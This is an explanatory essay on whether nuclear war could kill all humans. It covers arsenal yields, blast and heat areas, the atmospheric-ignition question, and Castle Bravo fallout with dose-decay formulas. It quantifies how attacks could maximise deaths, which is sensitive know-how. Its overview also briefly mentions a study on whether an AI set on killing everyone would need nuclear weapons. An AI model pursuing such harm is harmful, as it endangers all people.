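# Could Nuclear Weapons End Humanity? Blast, Fallout, Bunkers, Cobalt Bombs and Electromagnetic Pulse

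## What it would take to kill everyone

Nuclear war would cause human extinction if the explosions, or the fallout, cold and hunger that follow them, killed every person on Earth. Fission bombs get their energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. Hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful, use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei as well. The United States dropped two fission bombs on Japanese cities in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid, gives an estimate of 2,069 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017, a quarter of them in the atmosphere.

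Scientists have argued since the 1950s over whether a large enough nuclear war could leave nobody alive. At first they worried mostly about radioactive fallout. From 1983 the argument shifted to smoke from burning cities, which might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world.

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Discussions of nuclear war often confuse three outcomes. Mass death means that millions or billions of people die while states, farms and factories keep working in much of the world. Collapse of civilisation means that governments, power grids, industry and long-distance trade fail across most of the planet, however many people die. Extinction means that everyone dies, or that too few people survive to sustain a population. The smallest group that could recover probably numbers in the hundreds or thousands. If scattered bands of survivors dwindled and the last person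 died eighty years later, the war would still have caused extinction.

The collapse of civilisation could lead to extinction, but only if the survivors then failed at farming or died in a later disaster that a working society would have managed. An argument that a war would destroy civilisation therefore does not show that it would kill everyone, though people often treat it as if it did.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for caring about the difference between killing almost everyone and killing everyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He thought most people would see a larger gap between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit saw a larger gap between the two wars, because killing the last one per cent would also prevent all future generations from existing.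 The distinction matters even to readers who reject his valuation, because the physical requirements for the two wars differ so much.

Experts have also judged extinction much less likely than a billion deaths. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, polled people attending a conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimates for nuclear war before 2100 were 30 per cent for at least a million deaths, 10 per cent for at least a billion and 1 per cent for extinction. These estimates did not come from a model. Taken at face value, they imply that roughly one in ten wars that killed at least a billion people would kill everyone. Whether that seems too high depends on what one thinks would happen to the survivors.

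### The arithmetic of survivors

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of them would leave 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. At 99.9 per cent there would be 8.3 million survivors, and at 99.99 per cent, 830,000. Even a death rate of 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,300 people. They might be enough for humanity to survive, depending largely on whether they lived in one valley or in a thousand places out of reach of each other.

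Each extra nine in the death rate, as from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the number of survivors by ten. Each is probably harder to reach than the one before, because the people still alive tend to have had some protection, such as living on an island that nobody targeted, working in a mine or having a year's grain in store. Suppose that blast and fallout kill 99 per cent of humanity and famine then kills 99 per cent of the rest. If the two risks were independent, 830,000 people would survive. But the risks are linked, since a farming island far from any target has a good chance of surviving both. The link can also reduce the number of survivors, because sick and injured people starve sooner. Either way, multiplying large percentages can't show that everyone would die, and anyone who claims so has to show how the people hardest to kill would die.

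### How much explosive there is

A nuclear weapon's yield is the energy its explosion releases, measured as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million tons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use, some only after preparation. The other 2,442 were retired and awaiting dismantlement. An estimated 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

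The American estimate is reliable, because the 3,700 warheads that Kristensen and Korda now estimate is close to the official stockpile figure of 3,748 that the US Department of Energy published for 2023. The Russian estimate is less certain. The commander of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, but Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is more likely. An error of that size matters for arms control but hardly affects whether nuclear weapons could cause human extinction.

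Most modern warheads are several times to several dozen times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In Kristensen and Korda's tables, the most common American warhead, carried on submarines, yields 90 kilotons, and the largest American missile warhead yields 455. Russian submarine missiles carry 100-kiloton warheads. Russian land-based missiles mostly carry 250-kiloton warheads, though some carry warheads of 500 to 800 kilotons. British warheads yield about 100 kilotons and French submarine warheads about 150. India and Pakistan have each demonstrated yields of only about 12 kilotons, in their 1998 tests.

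Norwegian People's Aid estimates that all usable warheads have a combined yield of 2,032.8 megatons, equal to about 135,500 Hiroshima bombs. The table shows its estimates by state. The average yields are total yield divided by number of warheads.

| State | Usable warheads | Estimated yield (megatons) | Average per warhead (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 970.8 | 221 |
| United States | 3,700 | 678.7 | 183 |
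| China | 620 | 305.8 | 493 |
| France | 290 | 41 | 141 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 22.5 | 100 |
| India | 190 | 5.3 | 28 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 3.4 | 20 |
| Israel | 90 | 2.5 | 28 |
| North Korea | 60 | 3 | 50 |
| World | 9,745 | 2,032.8 | 209 |

Adding up the American weapons on Kristensen and Korda's list, each at its highest yield setting, gives about 670 megatons if nearly all the bombs for the B-2 aircraft are the 50-kiloton kind. That is within two per cent of the figure in the table. This checks only the addition, because Kristensen and Korda also contributed to the Norwegian survey. The least reliable entry is China's. Kristensen and Korda say the yields of Chinese warheads are not known, apart from the megaton-class warheads on older, less accurate missiles. If the Chinese average were 250 kilotons instead of 493, the world total would drop by about 150 megatons, or 7 per cent.

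The warheads that armed forces could use therefore total roughly 2,000 megatons. Putting retired warheads back into service would raise the total to about 2,500 megatons, if they matched the average yield. Deployed warheads, the only ones available at the start of a war that began without warning, total a little over 800 megatons at the same average.

The Cold War arsenals were much bigger, though the date of the peak depends on whether one counts warheads or explosive power. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest number of warheads at about 70,300, in 1986, nearly six times today's inventory. American explosive power peaked much earlier, in 1960, at 20,491 megatons, according to the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). That is ten times what the whole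 world has now. The United States then had 18,638 weapons, averaging 1.1 megatons each. Within a year the stockpile's total yield had nearly halved, to 10,948 megatons, while the number of weapons rose to 22,229. The American warhead count peaked in 1967, at 31,255, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010). As late as 1994 the United States alone had 2,375 megatons, more than all nine nuclear-armed states together in 2026.

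People who wrote around 1960 that the superpowers could kill everyone had far more explosive power in mind than today's arsenals contain, so applying their claim to the present requires new calculations. Kristensen and colleagues object to comparisons with the 1950s because present forces are vastly more capable. That is a fair point about destroying military targets, but better missiles don't increase the energy or radioactivity of the warheads they carry.

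The usable stockpile has grown every year since 2017, when Norwegian People's Aid counted 9,272 warheads. The total inventory is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release of 8 June, repeats the January numbers and reports two changes since then. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February with no successor, and in March President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said that France would stop publishing its size. China is expanding its arsenal fastest and might pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. If the average yield of its warheads stayed the same, this would add just under 200 megatons, or about 9 per cent, to the world total.

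### Height of burst and radiation dose

A warhead's effects depend on the height at which it explodes. In an airburst, the fireball does not touch the ground. The blast wave spreads over a wider area, which is why planners prefer airbursts against cities. The radioactive residue stays in very fine particles, which a large explosion carries into the stratosphere. They come down over weeks to years across a large part of the globe, and much of their radioactivity has decayed by then. In a ground burst, the fireball vaporises soil and sucks up debris. Radioactive atoms condense onto this heavier dust, and much of it falls downwind within about a day, while it is still intensely radioactive. An attacker would choose ground bursts for buried or hardened targets such as missile silos. A single warhead cannot produce both the widest blast and the worst local fallout, so any estimate that assumes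 both for the whole arsenal counts the same weapons twice.

The gray is the unit of absorbed radiation dose, equal to one joule of energy per kilogram of body tissue. The sievert adjusts that dose for how harmful each kind of radiation is. For gamma rays, the main external danger from fallout, one gray is about one sievert.

Without medical treatment, a whole-body dose of about 4 gray received within hours or a few days kills roughly half of people, usually within two months. Published estimates of this dose run from about 3 to 5 gray. Many people feel ill after 1 gray but nearly everyone recovers, while hardly anyone survives 10 gray. A dose of 4 gray warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree, but it breaks DNA in cells that divide quickly, above all in the bone marrow. The victim stops making blood cells and dies of infection or bleeding.

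The same 4 gray is far less deadly when spread over forty years, at a tenth of a gray a year. At that rate cells repair most of the damage as it happens and the marrow replaces the cells that die, so nobody develops radiation sickness. The main lasting harm is cancer. The usual rule for slow exposure is about 5 per cent extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert, or around 20 per cent for a dose of this size. That would be an unprecedented public health disaster, but it would not end a population, because most of the victims would be old enough to have had children first. Higher chronic doses, of a few tenths of a gray a year, can reduce fertility in people who otherwise feel well.

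### The test for each mechanism

To kill everyone, the effects of nuclear weapons would have to reach people in remote places, in shelters and in the southern hemisphere, and last longer than their supplies. The capitals of all nine nuclear-armed states are north of the equator, as are most of the places they would plausibly attack. Roughly a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, lives south of the equator. Some people are hard to reach even in the north. According to Norwegian People's Aid, five states each keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. A submerged crew of a hundred or more makes its own air and fresh water, but has to return for food after roughly three months.

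Many frightening mechanisms would not last long enough to kill everyone. A danger that fades in a month kills people with a week of food but spares those with a year's supply. A danger that lasts ten years outlasts nearly all food stores, so survival depends on whether anybody can still grow, catch or manufacture food during that time. A mechanism can also fail simply because it doesn't reach everyone, however deadly it is where it strikes.

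The cases below start with the blast and fire from every warhead exploding at once. The next three cover fallout, using the 1954 American test Castle Bravo as the example, Switzerland's shelters, and the cobalt bomb, which the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1950, including whether anyone has built one. Next are nuclear winter and how Australia and New Zealand might fare in the famine that would follow it. The last two are Starfish Prime, a 1962 explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse reached Hawaii, and a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND that bears on whether an AI set on killing everyone would need nuclear weapons.

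## How far blast and fire would reach if every warhead were fired

If every usable warhead exploded over a different piece of land, severe blast would cover less than half of one per cent of the Earth's land. The heat would cause serious burns across about three times that area. Blast and heat alone therefore could not kill everyone, but these percentages are a poor guide to the number of deaths, because most people live close together.

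### How blast and heat kill

A blast wave is a front of compressed air that moves outward faster than sound. Engineers measure its strength by its overpressure, the amount by which it exceeds normal air pressure (14.7 pounds per square inch, or psi, at sea level). According to *Air Blast Phenomena in Air and Surface Bursts*, a chapter of the standard American handbook on nuclear weapons, many structures suffer some damage at about 0.5 psi. At 5 psi most houses collapse. Falling walls, flying debris and violent wind cause most of the deaths, because the human body withstands pressure far better than a house does.

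The heat arrives first, as a flash of light. It travels in straight lines, so a solid wall gives good protection. The heat burns exposed skin and sets fire to thin, dry things such as leaves and newspapers, and those fires can spread through buildings and forests. According to the handbook's chapter *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects*, heat can injure people farther away than any other effect of the explosion.

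In *Preliminary Survey of Physical Effects Produced by a Super Bomb* (1949), written three years before the first hydrogen bomb test, the Los Alamos weapons physicists Reines and Suydam estimated the effects of a 40-megaton bomb on a man standing in the open. They found that pressure alone would crush him within an area of about 50 square kilometres, and heat would char his skin over about 2,300 square kilometres.

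The explosion also gives off a burst of gamma rays and neutrons, but air absorbs them within a few kilometres. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* notes that people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki close enough to get a lethal dose from this burst were more likely to die at once from blast or heat.

### Why many small bombs destroy more than one big one

The reach of the blast grows slowly with yield. A blast wave weakens as it spreads through a larger volume of air, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Doubling the radius of destruction therefore takes eight times the energy. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the handbook by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, gives the rule as

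d = d₁ × W^(1/3)

where W is the yield in kilotons, d₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton bomb produces a given overpressure, and d is the distance at which the larger bomb produces the same overpressure. The height of burst has to grow in the same proportion.

The area a blast damages grows with the square of its radius, and so with the yield to the two-thirds power, W^(2/3). A bomb with ten times the yield therefore wrecks only about 4.6 times the area. A single 10-megaton bomb would produce 5 psi or more over roughly 720 square kilometres. The same total yield would cover about 1,550 square kilometres if split into ten 1-megaton bombs, and about 3,300 if split into a hundred 100-kiloton bombs, provided the bombs were spaced so that their blast areas didn't overlap.

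American scientists used this argument in 1961, when the Soviet Union was preparing to test the largest bomb ever exploded, the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba. A bomb's weight rises roughly in proportion to its yield, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). A 100-megaton bomb would weigh about ten times as much as a 10-megaton one, but its blast would do the same damage only a little more than twice as far away. Several smaller bombs are also easier to deliver than one large one.

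### The land-area calculation

A 1-megaton airburst produces severe blast over about 155 square kilometres, a circle 7 kilometres in radius. Ladish's *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* takes this figure from an online calculator. Blast radius scales with the cube root of yield, so for a 300-kiloton warhead the radius is 4.7 kilometres and the area about 70 square kilometres.

Suppose that all 9,745 usable warheads had a yield of 300 kilotons, which is generous, since the estimated average is 209. Spread out so that no two circles overlapped, they would cover

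9,745 × 70 km² ≈ 680,000 km²

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so the warheads would cover 0.46 per cent of it, an area a little smaller than Texas. Adding the retired warheads raises the share to 0.57 per cent. Using the average yield for each country instead of 300 kilotons lowers it to about 0.35 per cent.

Heat fades more slowly with distance than blast, because the flash spreads over the surface of a sphere instead of filling its volume. In perfectly clear air, doubling the radius of burns would take four times the energy, compared with eight times for blast, though haze and dust absorb some of the heat. On a clear day, a 300-kiloton airburst would cause third-degree burns on bare skin out to roughly 7 or 8 kilometres. A circle with an 8-kilometre radius covers 200 square kilometres, and one such circle for every usable warhead would cover 1.3 per cent of the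 world's land in total. If fires spread until every circle had doubled in radius, the share would be about 5 per cent.

Ladish makes a similar calculation with 14,000 warheads of 1 megaton each and gets 2.17 million square kilometres. He compares this with 510 million square kilometres of land, but that is the surface of the whole planet, oceans included. His area is 1.5 per cent of the actual land, which is still far too little for blast to kill everyone. But the mistake changes his result for cities. He takes 2 per cent of the same wrong total as the world's urban area and concludes that the warheads could not cover even a quarter of it. Two per cent of the actual land is about 3 million square kilometres, and his warheads would cover more than 70 per cent of that.

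### Why the area misleads

Estimates of the world's urban land range from about 0.3 million to more than 3 million square kilometres, depending on what counts as urban. By the lowest estimate, the circles of severe blast from today's arsenals could cover every city on Earth. An attacker trying to kill as many people as possible could therefore do far more harm than a figure of half a per cent suggests.

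A 70-square-kilometre circle holds about 700,000 people in a city with 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, but only 7,000 on farmland with 100 per square kilometre. An attacker would hit the most crowded targets first, so each further warhead would kill fewer people. Reaching a billion people on such farmland would take more than 140,000 warheads, twice as many as the world had at the peak in 1986. Killing them all would take still more, because many people inside the 5 psi circle would survive.

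Published estimates for a war between the United States and Russia vary widely, mostly because they assume different targets. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war that began with battlefield weapons in Europe, moved to attacks on nuclear forces, and ended with each side striking the other's 30 most important cities with five to ten warheads per city. They estimated 34 million deaths and 57 million injuries in the first few hours, not counting later deaths from fallout.

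In 2008, the atmospheric scientists Owen Toon, Alan Robock and Richard Turco considered a much wider attack, in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each struck populated areas in the United States, Russia, China and several other countries. They estimated 770 million casualties, including the injured, or about one in nine of the people then alive. About six billion people would have been unharmed by blast or fire.

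Even inside the countries under attack, many people would probably live through the first weeks. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1979 that a large Soviet attack on military and economic targets would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans, including early deaths from fallout. It estimated that American retaliation would kill 20 to 40 per cent of the Soviet population. Much of the spread in these figures came from different assumptions about how many people would find shelter and how many warheads would explode at ground level.

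Ladish adds that a real war would involve only some countries, so blast would spare most of Africa, South America and Australia. That is a good argument about wars between states, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who wanted to kill everyone. Even that attacker would have far too few warheads to hit every village.

### Teller's 10,000-megaton bomb

In July 1954 Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, told the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission that his laboratory at Livermore was designing two bombs. Gnomon would have a yield of 1,000 megatons, and its explosion would set off Sundial, which would have a yield of 10,000 megatons. Sundial's yield would be about five times that of all today's usable warheads combined.

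The design's yield had no obvious upper limit, because each stage of a hydrogen bomb can ignite a larger one. But at about 5 kilotons of yield per kilogram, close to the best that designers have achieved, Sundial would have weighed some 2,000 tonnes, far too much for any aircraft. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) repeats a story that Teller kept a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard during the Second World War, with a delivery method beside each. He had written "Backyard" beside the largest, because it would probably kill everyone on Earth wherever it was detonated.

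Sundial's blast would not have done that. If the cube-root rule holds at such a yield, the bomb would have produced at least 5 psi out to about 150 kilometres, an area about the size of the Republic of Ireland. The same energy split among 300-kiloton warheads would cover more than thirty times that area.

The true reach would be shorter still, because the atmosphere is thin. Reines and Suydam noted that it would be only about 8 kilometres deep if all of it were as dense as air at sea level. They estimated that a 40-megaton bomb is just powerful enough to push a column of air out through the top, much as an underwater explosion vents through the surface. The blast near the ground then weakens sooner because the air above no longer supports it. They calculated that beyond about 150 megatons, extra yield would hardly extend the distance at which the overpressure reaches 14.7 psi, which would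 stay at around 11 kilometres. They called this a rough guide, and no country has tested a bomb large enough to check it.

Reines and Suydam noted that this limit does not apply to heat. A 1963 study described by Wellerstein suggested that a 10,000-megaton explosion 45 kilometres up could start fires across a circle 800 kilometres wide. That circle would cover about 500,000 square kilometres, which is almost the size of France but only a third of one per cent of the Earth's land. Setting fire to all the land would take about 300 bombs of that size, even if the circles fitted together without gaps.

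Teller's audience was appalled for another reason. In the minutes that Wellerstein quotes, one committee member raised the danger of fallout, objecting that the bomb "would contaminate the earth". The chairman, Isidor Rabi, thought the proposal was an "advertising stunt". Livermore nevertheless worked on Gnomon for several more years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place. In 1959 US Air Force leaders put off taking a position on a 1,000-megaton weapon, partly because its lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders.

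### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy they released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too. Fusion would then spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the two reactions the physicists considered, in which nitrogen nuclei might fuse with each other or with hydrogen from water vapour.

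Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the American bomb project. Compton later recalled that the two also discussed whether the hydrogen in the oceans might ignite, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Calculations soon persuaded the physicists that it was safe to go on.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if the newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The three chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched, whatever their speed, that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all of that energy stayed in the hot air.

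The air still lost energy faster than it gained it. Hot nuclei transfer energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The X-rays pass easily through the surrounding air, carrying the energy away without heating that air enough to react. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that these losses "always overcompensate the gains".

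The margin between energy losses and gains shrank as the temperature rose. At a little over 100 billion degrees, hundreds of times hotter than the inside of an exploding hydrogen bomb, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have to heat a great deal of air to that temperature. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that the fast particles from the reactions would escape from any ball of air much less than 57 metres in radius. Heating just the nitrogen nuclei in a ball of that size would take roughly 18,000 megatons, nearly nine times the yield of all today's usable warheads. In a larger ball, escaping X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry off some of the electrons' energy.

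The three physicists did not claim complete certainty, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they called for further work. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood returned to the problem with better physics in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They also calculated that an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if seawater held twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. That is about ten thousand times the combined yield of every usable warhead in the world.

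## Castle Bravo, 1954, and how fallout kills

Fallout can kill people far beyond the reach of blast and heat, but fallout strong enough to kill quickly lands on a limited area and loses most of its strength within weeks. The rest spreads around the world and is much too weak to kill quickly. If every usable warhead exploded, people in the northern hemisphere would probably receive less than a tenth of a gray from worldwide fallout over fifty years. A dose of 4 gray within a few days kills about half the people who receive it.

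### The test at Bikini

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, the largest of any American explosion. Its planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that the designers expected lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, to do very little, but neutrons turned some of it into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The full official explanation is still classified.

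The fireball grew to about 5 kilometres across within seconds and sucked up some ten million tons of pulverised coral. After five minutes, the top of the cloud was 35 kilometres high. After ten minutes, its head was 120 kilometres wide and debris was already falling from its base. These figures come from *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

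The planners had wrongly forecast that the inhabited islands would be safe. In 1952 they had tested a 10.4-megaton bomb in a similar place and could account for only about 5 per cent of its debris. Many of them concluded that a large explosion would throw most of its radioactive material into the stratosphere and that it would stay there until it was nearly harmless. Their forecast for Bravo therefore treated the source of the fallout as a column only 24 kilometres wide. But the huge cloud head was full of coarse grains that fell straight back down. Samples from Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 180 kilometres to the east, contained particles up to half a millimetre across, about seven times the thickness of a human hair.

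Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this. The winds that mattered were within about 10 degrees of the forecast, a normal error. They also doubt that the unexpected yield was to blame, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 29 kilometres high and 72 kilometres wide. Ristvet worked for the agency and Kunkle for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, so neither was a disinterested judge of the people who ran the test. But later measurements support their main point. Aircraft flew through the clouds of other megaton-range ground bursts in 1956, and dose rates were five to ten times higher in the head than in the stem.

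### How fallout forms

When uranium or plutonium nuclei split, each leaves two lighter nuclei. These fission products are mostly radioactive, and a megaton of fission makes about 57 kilograms of them. Fusion makes none, although its neutrons can turn other materials radioactive. About two-thirds of Bravo's yield came from fission, so it made roughly 570 kilograms of fission products. They weighed less than a ten-millionth as much as the coral they stuck to.

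The coral determined where the fission products went. They start as vapour in the fireball and, as it cools, condense onto whatever grains are present. In an airburst the only grains are tiny specks of the bomb itself, but Bravo's fireball was full of coral grains large enough to fall. The Bravo planners assumed that the smallest dangerous grains fell at about 1.5 kilometres an hour and so would take 20 hours to fall from a height of 30 kilometres, while larger grains fell much faster.

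The height at which a bomb explodes can therefore affect its fallout more than its yield does. The National Security Archive compares Bravo with the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, which had more than three times the yield but much milder radioactive effects because its fireball never touched the ground. The comparison slightly exaggerates the importance of height, since the Soviet designers also reduced the fallout by getting about 97 per cent of the Tsar Bomba's energy from fusion.

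Local and global fallout come from the same fission products, so the more of them an explosion drops nearby, the less it spreads around the world. Willard Libby, a chemist who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, used this to argue for testing on reefs, where the coral would carry radioactive material down nearby. Other advisers at the time thought this was unproven.

Gamma rays from fallout on the ground and on roofs pass through the whole body and cause most of the early deaths. Beta particles, which are fast electrons, travel less than a millimetre through flesh, but they burn the skin if the dust stays on it. People also swallow and inhale fallout. The thyroid gland collects its radioactive iodine, and bones take up its strontium in place of calcium.

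### Rongelap and the Lucky Dragon

Powder began to fall on Rongelap about five hours after the explosion. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* recounts that many islanders took it for snow, played in it and ate it. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, suspected what it was and closed the wells and cisterns. American monitors reached the village the next evening and measured 1.4 roentgens an hour. The roentgen is an older unit of gamma radiation, and 100 roentgens give a person a little under 1 gray. A destroyer took the islanders away the following morning, two days after the explosion.

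The task force estimated that the 64 people from Rongelap Island received about 130 roentgens, and 18 people fishing at a neighbouring atoll about 80. Later medical studies raised the Rongelap figure to 1.75 gray. Many of the islanders felt sick, and their eyes and skin itched and burned. Two to four weeks later they developed skin burns, worst on the tops of their feet, and some lost hair. Their blood counts fell, then began to recover in April. Nobody died of radiation sickness. On Utirik, farther east, doctors found no illness among 154 people whose estimated dose was 17 roentgens. The task force left about 400 people on Ailuk, where it expected a somewhat lower dose, although Kunkle and Ristvet think it had enough ships to move them.

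The delayed harm was serious, especially to children. A one-year-old on Rongelap may have received 20 gray to the thyroid. Between 1993 and 1997, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues screened 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). Some of these cancers would have occurred without the fallout. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for as much as 55 per cent of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll.

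The Japanese tuna boat Lucky Dragon No. 5 was roughly 150 kilometres east of the explosion, outside the zone the United States had declared dangerous. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness during the two-week voyage home. A medical case report, *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor*, puts their doses at 1.7 to 6.9 gray. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that nobody aboard could have survived more than about 500 roentgens, though a dose spread over two weeks is easier to survive than the same dose in a day.

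One of the crew, the radio operator Aikichi Kuboyama, died almost seven months later. American doctors blamed the treatment, which had included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, but they had examined few of the patients. The other 22 men left hospital. People can therefore survive severe fallout sickness, at least when there are only about two dozen patients and a whole country's hospitals are available to treat them.

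The boat's return made the test public. Protests followed in many countries, and Prime Minister Nehru of India called for a halt to testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), people in Melbourne wait for fallout from a northern war to drift south and kill them.

### How quickly the danger fades

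A single radioactive substance loses half its strength in each half-life. Fallout contains hundreds of substances, with half-lives from fractions of a second to many years. The short-lived ones give off their energy fastest and disappear first, so the mixture weakens very quickly at the start and then more and more slowly. A simple formula describes this well for about the first six months:

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

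Here t is the number of hours since the explosion, R₁ is the dose rate at one hour and R(t) is the dose rate at time t. Because 7^1.2 is about 10, the dose rate falls tenfold whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold.

Adding up the dose rate between hours a and b gives the total dose outdoors:

D = 5 × R₁ × (a^(−0.2) − b^(−0.2))

Suppose that heavy fallout has already come down one hour after an explosion, and that the dose rate is then 1,000 roentgens an hour.

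| Time since the explosion | Dose rate (roentgens an hour) | Total outdoors since hour one (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 0 |
| 7 hours | 97 | 1,610 |
| 49 hours | 9.4 | 2,700 |
| 14 days | 0.9 | 3,440 |
| 14 weeks | 0.09 | 3,940 |

Someone who stayed outdoors until day 14 would receive about 3,400 roentgens, several times a fatal dose. Nearly half of that would arrive in the first six hours, including 400 roentgens in the first half-hour. Shelter therefore matters most at the beginning, when people have had the least time to find it.

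If the dose rate outdoors was 1 roentgen an hour on day 14, a person who left shelter then and lived outside would receive about 20 roentgens in the first day and 200 in the next two weeks. Ladish writes that people could survive outside after several weeks, which is true of most contaminated land. In the worst places, they would have to stay indoors most of the time for longer, or leave.

The Bravo measurements can be used to check the formula. On Rongelap, a reading of 1.4 roentgens an hour 36 hours after the explosion corresponds to about 100 roentgens an hour one hour after it. If all the fallout had arrived at hour five, someone who stayed outdoors until the evacuation would have received about 140 roentgens, close to the task force's estimate of 130. The match is partly luck, because the powder took hours to come down and people spent some time indoors. On Utirik, monitors measured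 0.16 roentgens an hour on the third day. From that reading, the formula gives 0.12 for the next morning, when the monitors measured 0.10 to 0.13.

Over several years, the formula overestimates the radiation. For Rongelap in the summer of 1957, it gives about 4 roentgens a year, but the measured rate was 0.5. By then many of the longer-lived substances had decayed too, and rain had washed some of the rest into the soil. The islanders moved back that year. They left again in 1985 because contamination still made locally grown food unsafe.

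### Whether lethal fallout could cover the land

Ladish uses an online calculator to estimate that a 1-megaton ground burst would produce at least 100 rads (1 gray) an hour over about 8,000 square kilometres. For 14,000 such warheads, he gets 112 million square kilometres. He again compares this with the planet's whole surface instead of its land. Fallout at that level would cover three-quarters of the land, which is a much more alarming result than he reports.

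However, his total yield is about seven times too high. The area under fallout grows roughly in proportion to yield, so today's 2,033 megatons of usable warheads would cover about 16 million square kilometres, or 11 per cent of the Earth's land, if every warhead exploded at ground level and no two fallout areas overlapped.

Ladish's threshold also makes the lethal area look bigger than it is. The calculator gives the dose rate one hour after the explosion. If fallout reached a place on the 100-rad-per-hour line at hour five, someone who stayed outdoors there for two weeks would receive about 200 rads, which most people survive. Rongelap was roughly on that line. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bravo's own fallout covered 7,000 square miles (about 18,000 square kilometres). That is 1,200 square kilometres per megaton, and at that rate today's arsenals would cover 1.6 per cent of the world's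 land. This figure is uncertain too, because most of Bravo's fallout fell in the open sea and was never measured.

The European Commission's research centre estimated in 2008 that 95 per cent of humanity lived on about a tenth of the land. On the more pessimistic of the two figures, an attacker who wanted to kill everyone could in principle contaminate nearly all of that tenth, far more land than blast could reach. The 5 per cent living elsewhere would still number over 400 million.

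In practice the attacker would achieve much less. Fallout spreads downwind in long plumes, so the attacker could not match it closely to where people live. Plumes would overlap in some places, miss others and drift out to sea. Many people under the plumes would also survive by sheltering, since a cellar or a metre of earth cuts the dose many times over.

In a real war, local fallout would mainly threaten people downwind of missile silos and other hardened targets. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, an international study from the 1980s often called SCOPE 28, considered a war of about 6,000 megatons. It estimated that fallout in the first few days could kill unsheltered people across about 7 per cent of the land in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries.

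### Fallout that goes around the world

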